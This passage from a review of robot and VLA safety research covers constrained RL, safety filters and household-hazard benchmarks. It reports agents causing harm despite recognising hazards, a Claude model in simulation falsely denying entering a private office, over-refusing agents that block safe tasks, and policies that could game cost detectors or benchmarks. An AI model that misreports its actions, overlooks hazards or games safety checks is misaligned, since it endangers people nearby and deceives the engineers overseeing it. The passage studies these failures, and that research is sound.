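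Tayal and Nambi also tested the value network on the wheeled robot without the strict division between reward and safety, using it as an ordinary penalty with a multiplier. The safety cost was 7.8, compared with 6.9 for the full method and 14.6 for SafeVLA, but the success rate was only 0.33, compared with 0.54 for the full method. The value network therefore seems to account for most of the safety improvement, while the strict division mainly prevents over-caution.

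### Do VLM scores anticipate danger?

A VLM's score is most valuable if it worsens before a collision, while the robot can still act. In *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested this with CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. They compared each image with descriptions of safe and dangerous situations, such as a car about to hit a barrier. The safe score added a bonus to the reward, and the average danger score helped set the Lagrange multiplier.

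The policies drove simulated vehicles and were not VLAs. In the hardest of three traffic settings, the share of runs with a cost more than four times the limit fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. In the easiest setting it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, and in the middle one it barely changed. Part of the improvement in the hardest setting may come from inactivity, since 28.6% of runs with the CLIP scores had no cost but almost no return, compared with 5.2% without them.

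Tetteh and Fleming recorded 360 runs in a racing simulator to test whether CLIP's scores gave any warning of a contact. They compared the scores in the 40 steps before a contact with those at other steps without contact. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen step from the first group has a higher score than one from the second, so chance is 0.5. They tried several warning times and four versions of the score, and every AUC was below chance, between 0.149 and 0.497. The number of steps since the start predicted contact slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.61.

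The multiplier could not have responded to a warning, because its updates used the danger score averaged over many thousands of steps, which erases the order of events. When Tetteh and Fleming removed the averaged score from the logged updates and recalculated them, the multiplier changed by less than 0.0004.

These results don't carry over directly to ShieldVLA, which uses a newer VLM, prompts it with specific questions and keeps the timing of each score. The racing test is also unusual, because no policy completed even the first stage of the track. But Tayal and Nambi's own figures support the same conclusion. On images from shortly before contact, their best scorer reached an AUC of only 0.61. A smaller VLM reached 0.50 or 0.55, depending on the questions, yet the wheeled robot trained on its scores had a cost of 7.6, not much higher than the 6.9 with the larger VLM.

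ShieldVLA's improvement therefore probably comes from the value network, which can learn from images where the robot is already touching something and pass the low margin back to the moments before, rather than from the VLM predicting danger. In another test that supports this, Tayal and Nambi replaced the VLM's ratings with a signal for contact or no contact. The cost fell further in two of four environments, from 6.9 to 2.8 for the wheeled robot and from 3.5 to 1.2 for the arm, but success fell too. The VLM's detailed ratings seem to help the robot act confidently where it is safe more than they help it avoid collisions.

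### Safety layers added without retraining

Fine-tuning has to be repeated for every new VLA. Hu and colleagues leave the VLA unchanged and correct its movements with a control barrier function. Their system, AEGIS, uses a VLM to identify the object most likely to obstruct the instructed task. An object detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras measure its shape, and a program encloses it in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another. At every step, a filter makes the smallest change to the VLA's movement that keeps the two ellipsoids apart. This takes about a third of a millisecond.

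On SafeLIBERO, the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs without AEGIS and 68.9% with it. Its task success rate also rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the arm knocked obstacles into its own path less often.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system picks the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the object and the gripper. These conditions evidently fail often, since 31% of runs still had a collision. The system discards the farthest 20% of the measured points to remove noise, which can make the ellipsoid too small. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar layer, based on ATACOM, that restricts the actions available to any general-purpose policy.

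AEGIS did much worse when *SafeDojo* tested it on the VLA trained with collision-free demonstrations. It cut the share of runs with a collision from 36.1% to 18.5%, lower than any of the training methods did. But task success fell from 52.1% to 32.4%, and collision-free success from 39.0% to 28.5%. The likely cause, which Hu and colleagues had noticed in their own tests, is that the filter can push the arm into positions that weren't in the VLA's training data, and the VLA may then fail to resume the task. A filter probably helps overall when the VLA would otherwise collide in most runs, and does more harm than good when the VLA already avoids collisions fairly well.

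This is the opposite of the problem with policies that come to depend on their shield, because the VLA never learned to work with a filter. Fine-tuning the VLA with the filter on, as in CBF-RL, might solve both problems, but none of these studies tried it.

Moving obstacles are a harder test for filters that use a VLM to find obstacles. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, point out that querying the VLM at every step takes too long, so these filters look for obstacles only once, at the start. The researchers imitated such a filter and tested it with obstacles that moved into the arm's way. Collisions occurred in 71% of runs, only slightly fewer than the 76% without a filter.

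Park and colleagues' own filter uses information from the VLA's attention heads, internal components that give more weight to certain parts of an image. They found one head that reliably points to the object the robot is about to approach. The filter treats every other object as an obstacle and updates all their positions about 20 times a second. This reduced collisions with moving obstacles to 27% of runs. With stationary obstacles, it did slightly worse on average than the filter that received obstacle positions only once but got exact values from the simulator.

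### Objects, simulation and people

None of these studies trained or tested a VLA beside a person. SafeVLA's five hazards concern furniture, household objects and equipment. ShieldVLA ran only in simulation. Hu and colleagues tried AEGIS on a real arm but present those results as a video without success rates. Only SafeDojo reports counts from real hardware, with 50 trials per method and a box as the obstacle. Even 50 trials without contact would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%.

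Some of the results should still carry over. A VLA that keeps its arm away from a box has learned to account for objects other than its target, and one that stops when it can't do the task is safer for people nearby. The simulated collision rates are also a warning, because a method that hits a stationary obstacle in more than a quarter of its runs is unlikely to do better with a person's moving arm.

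Other parts of the approach would have to change for robots that work near people. The obstacles that Park and colleagues used moved in a straight line for 1.5 seconds, more slowly than the robot's arm, and then stopped, whereas a person's hand can change direction partway through a movement. SafeDojo's world model would have to predict both where the hand goes and how the person responds to the robot, but its training data contain no people to learn this from.

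The cost would also need a different definition. Any contact with a box can count as a failure, but under the same rule a robot that hands over a cup or helps someone dress would learn to stay away from people, which is the problem ContactRL was designed to avoid. A cost based on the energy limits for each body part would be more useful, since a simulator can estimate the speed and mass behind a contact. Neither can be estimated by a VLM from a single image.

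## Recognising household hazards and acting on them

Contact limits and shields would not stop a robot from putting a bottle of pills beside a baby, or closing a microwave door on a cat. The danger depends on what the objects are, what state they are in and who is nearby. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call this problem *semantic safety* in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They note that until recently, robot safety research mostly dealt with avoiding collisions and reducing hazards right next to the robot.

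A VLM agent should have an advantage in recognising household hazards, because it has learned about cats, pills and toddlers from text and images. But it has to use that knowledge while also working out where to put the gripper.

### LBJ-Bench

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with LBJ-Bench, a set of simulated tabletop scenes. In 91 of them, the robot can avoid harm only by not carrying out the instruction. Another 12 scenes involve the same kinds of action with nothing at risk. The team drew the hazards from housing and child-safety guidance and from home-insurance surveys, and sorted them into fire, heat contact, collision, electricity, poisoning and property damage.

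Each agent receives camera images and replies with up to three commands, such as to pick up whatever is at a given point in the image. It then sees the result and continues. It can also refuse. The team told the agents that everything in the images was real but didn't mention safety. After every step, a program checks whether the simulator has reached a harmful state, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner.

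In a separate test, the agent saw the same image and instruction without controlling the robot, and answered yes or no to whether carrying out the instruction would be a safety risk. The table shows seven of the twelve agents:

| Agent | Judged risky when asked | Refused when acting | Caused harm | Completed safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
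| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

Ten of the twelve agents judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky, but only the first two in the table refused in more than 70% of episodes. Together, the twelve agents refused in 27.3% of hazardous episodes, failed in 35.3% and caused harm in 37.4%. Qwen3-VL-235B caused the least harm, but it could hardly do the safe tasks either.

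These results may overstate how well the models recognise hazards. Asking directly about risk hints at the answer, and the team asked only about hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. Even so, an agent that calls 95.6% of instructions risky but refuses only 12.8% of them is clearly not acting on its own judgment.

Agents did worst when the instruction sounded harmless. In 34 scenes, the instruction is an ordinary request, such as turning on the stove, and only the image shows the danger. Agents caused harm in 49.7% of those episodes, compared with 25.2% of episodes in scenes where the original instruction describes something harmful.

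Poisoning was the hardest category. In these tasks, the robot is told to put a closed medicine bottle or a cleaning product beside food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. Agents refused only 6.7% of the time and caused harm in 61.1% of episodes. Poisoning scenes accounted for about 56 of Claude Fable 5.2's 71 harmful episodes, and its harm rate across the other five categories combined was under 8%. But "harm" here means only that the bottle ended up in the wrong place. The overall harm rate gives equal weight to a closed bottle next to the bread and a hot pan on a baby, although the first is a much milder failure.

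After each set of movements, the agent writes a short thought. Chang and colleagues had a language model sort the harmful episodes by these thoughts:

- In 48.7%, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard.
- In 26.2%, it mentioned one of them but showed no sign of seeing a danger.
- In 16.3%, it saw a danger and went ahead anyway, often while trying to work around it.
- In 8.7%, it misread the scene, for example by taking a lit stove to be off.

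GPT-6 Astra planned to keep clear of the cat while closing the microwave, but hit the cat anyway. Failures like this, in which the agent recognised the hazard but still caused harm, made up two-thirds of Claude Fable 5.2's harmful episodes. An agent's short thought can leave out a hazard it noticed, so counts based on these thoughts may overstate how often agents overlooked the hazard completely.

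### VLAs that are harmless because they fail

Chang and colleagues also ran eight VLAs in the same scenes. A VLA can't refuse in words, so they counted it as declining if the gripper stayed within 3 cm of its starting point and touched nothing. Only one VLA did this, in 4.4% of hazardous episodes, and it completed none of the safe scenes.

The team then fine-tuned three of the VLAs on 540 demonstrations without hazards. These demonstrations included the baby and the pets, but only with harmless objects such as toy cars and fruit.

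| VLA | Safe scenes completed: before, after | Harm: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 19.4%, 38.9% | 19.0%, 34.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 0%, 33.3% | 2.0%, 13.8% |
| OpenVLA | 0%, 16.7% | 1.1%, 11.0% |

All three became more capable and more harmful. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the harm rate stayed close to the completion rate, which is roughly what one would expect if the robot ignored the hazard.

A version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that other researchers had trained for safety caused harm in 20.9% of episodes, slightly more than the ordinary version. It did about half as much harm in heat-contact scenes, but more than twice as much in collision scenes. Its safety training evidently didn't carry over to every kind of hazard.

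On real hardware too, a model can do little harm simply because it fails at the tasks it attempts. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboHarm, which compares how models respond to five unsafe tasks in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. One task is to drop a power bank into a pot of water. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported early results from 100 real-robot trials per model in *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20% of the tasks and completed 34%. MolmoAct2, a VLA, refused none but completed only 6%, so it would seem safer if only completed tasks were compared.

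### Claude models in text and in control of a robot

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with five Claude models. Its two lead authors did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Each model faced six everyday scenarios, first as text hypotheticals and then while controlling a simulated robot.

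The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected it had been inside.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so these figures are not real-world rates. The two figures also come from a set of 30 combinations of model and scenario, and are presumably among the more striking ones. A result of 30 in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 40% in that scenario, but it can't show how often a home robot would meet such a situation.

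The two failures probably need different remedies. If Haiku didn't identify the person as a toddler, training it further on the dangers of knives wouldn't help. Fable's denial was at least partly a failure of honesty, since it had some information about where it had been. That matters to an engineer who relies on the robot's own reports to count incidents.

Such mistakes also happen outside simulators. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, which was controlling a real robot arm, to wipe an object with a wet tissue and to carry a cup of water across the workspace. The object was a bare memory module, and the water's path passed over another one. The agent carried out both tasks. Each was tried only once, so the test gives no failure rate.

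### Seeing, reasoning and acting

An agent that puts a knife within a child's reach may have failed to see the child, failed to recognise the danger, or recognised it and still chosen the wrong action. Three other benchmarks help distinguish these failures. They were used to test older models than LBJ-Bench was, so the comparisons within each study are more useful than the absolute rates.

Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, placed hazards in 30 simulated kitchens. For example, a phone lies in the sink where the robot is about to wash a knife, and the robot should take it out first. One copy of a model looks for hazards in the scene, while another copy chooses the robot's next action. The researchers ran both tests with images alone and with an added text description of the visible objects. The best of the eleven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got these results:

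| Input | Recognised the hazard | Took the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 52.5% | 33.1% |
| Images and description | 92.5% | 60.1% |

The description raised recognition by 40 percentage points, which means that much of the difficulty was visual. But even with the description, the model often didn't act on types of hazard it could recognise. It recognised 76.5% of the trip hazards but removed only 11.8%. It recognised and removed all of the fire hazards.

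A model can also deal with a hazard it hasn't recognised. From images alone, the model recognised half of the food-spoilage hazards but dealt with all of them, perhaps because the safe action was also the usual one. The researchers ran this model on only 100 examples, so the results for single categories are rough. They also gave it a correct history of earlier actions at every step, which a robot making its own mistakes wouldn't have.

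*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) described every scene in text, so the models didn't have to interpret images. The best model correctly judged whether an action was safe for 92.6% of 1,000 single actions, half of which were safe. The models then had to plan 243 longer tasks, in scenes with an average of 12 hazards and 96 objects. To microwave a potato, for example, a robot may have to take a metal spoon out of the microwave, choose a plate that isn't metal, and close the fridge afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78.19% of these tasks safely, and every other model was below 65%.

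Some of that drop is expected because the chance of missing at least one hazard grows with the number of hazards. Qwen3-32B, the best model on single actions, caught 91.8% of the unsafe ones. At that rate, it would catch all of 12 independent hazards only 36% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2%, which would raise that figure to 91%, but it also called 22.7% of the safe actions unsafe. A long household task therefore requires much better than 90% accuracy at each step.

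### Better planners can make more dangerous plans

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured planning ability and awareness of danger separately. Their benchmark, DESPITE, represents each danger as a side effect of an action. For example, putting a knife on the table adds 1 to a danger counter only if a child is near the table. The model isn't told about this rule. If it is asked to put the knife down when a child is near the table, it can choose the table or a drawer. Both plans reach the goal, but only the drawer keeps the knife away from the child.

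Let $F$ be the share of tasks for which a model finds a plan that works, and $A$ the share in which it avoids the danger, whether or not its plan works. Across 23 models, the share of tasks completed safely was very close to

$$S \approx F \times A$$

The share of tasks with a working but dangerous plan is then about $F(1-A)$. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, had an $F$ of 0.5% and an $A$ of 41.4%, which gives about 0.3%. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B had an $F$ of 52.5% and an $A$ of 52.0%, which gives about 25%. The larger model scored somewhat higher on awareness of danger, but it would do far more harm because far more of its plans worked. The fine-tuned VLAs in LBJ-Bench show the same pattern.

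Among the 18 open-source models, planning ability ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with size, while awareness of danger stayed between 38% and 57%. Three proprietary models that reason before answering reached 71% to 81% on danger awareness, which was still not enough to make planning safe. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to find a working plan for only 0.4% of tasks but produced dangerous plans for more than 28%.

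### Reminders and separate checks

If an agent recognises a danger when asked but overlooks it while acting, a reminder might help. Chang and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling their agents that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings. Refusals rose from 27.3% to 36.6% and harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4%, a useful gain for such a small change. Asking the agents to write down their reasoning before acting made almost no difference.

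A more forceful remedy would be to ask the risk question before every task and block the task if the answer is yes. GPT-6 Luna judged 95.6% of the hazardous instructions risky, so this check would have blocked nearly all of them. Chang and colleagues didn't test it, and its value would depend on how many harmless instructions it also blocked. Gemini 3 Pro's false alarms in CAPSafe suggest that it could block many.

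Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tried a related design, in which one agent recognises the hazard and another deals with it, but it improved the results only slightly. Removing a hazard is harder than refusing a task, so a check that only stops the robot might do better.

### What a cost can teach

The harm checks in these benchmarks could also serve as costs in reinforcement learning, though training could then remove only the hazards they detect. LBJ-Bench's program already tests for a harmful state after every step, much as SafeVLA's simulator checked for its five hazards during constrained fine-tuning.

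Suppose a household robot causes five fire hazards and five misplaced medicines per 100 tasks. A detector catches 90% of the fire hazards and 10% of the misplaced medicines, so it records an average of 5 hazards per 100 tasks. The engineer sets a limit of 1 detected hazard per 100 tasks. Training can meet this limit by cutting the fire hazards to 0.5 without reducing the number of misplaced medicines, since $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.95$. The robot is then within its limit but still causes 5.5 hazards per 100 tasks. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the average penalty is $0.9\lambda$ for a fire hazard but only $0.1\lambda$ for a misplaced medicine, so the policy also has much less incentive to avoid misplacing medicines.

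A simulator has blind spots of this kind. Chang and colleagues reduced 57 causes of household harm to 17, partly because objects in their simulator have no temperature or contents. The simulator can't represent a gas leak or burning clothes, so a cost computed in it would never include them. A VLM could label hazards that a simulator can't compute, as in ShieldVLA, but SafetyALFRED's results from images alone suggest that it would miss many. The VLM would probably do better as a separate judge that answers one direct question than as an agent that also moves the arm.

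The cost should also reflect severity. Farag and colleagues had two language models score 41 causes of harm from 1 to 10. Three people compared 30 pairs of hazards, and the majority agreed with the order given by the scores for 28 of the pairs. An engineer could use such scores as a first draft of the weights.

A robot trained only on dangerous scenes can avoid every safety penalty by never moving. Its training also needs safe scenes, where it earns a reward for doing the task, and tasks like the one with the knife and the drawer, which it can finish safely by taking extra steps.

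*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of six models on eleven simulated robot tasks, includes harmless controls and safe alternatives for a similar reason. Its author warns that developers can optimise for a published benchmark without improving the underlying behaviour, and is building a held-out set of test tasks. This precaution matters more with reinforcement learning, because a policy trained on LBJ-Bench's 91 scenes could learn to leave that microwave open but still shut a cupboard door on the cat.
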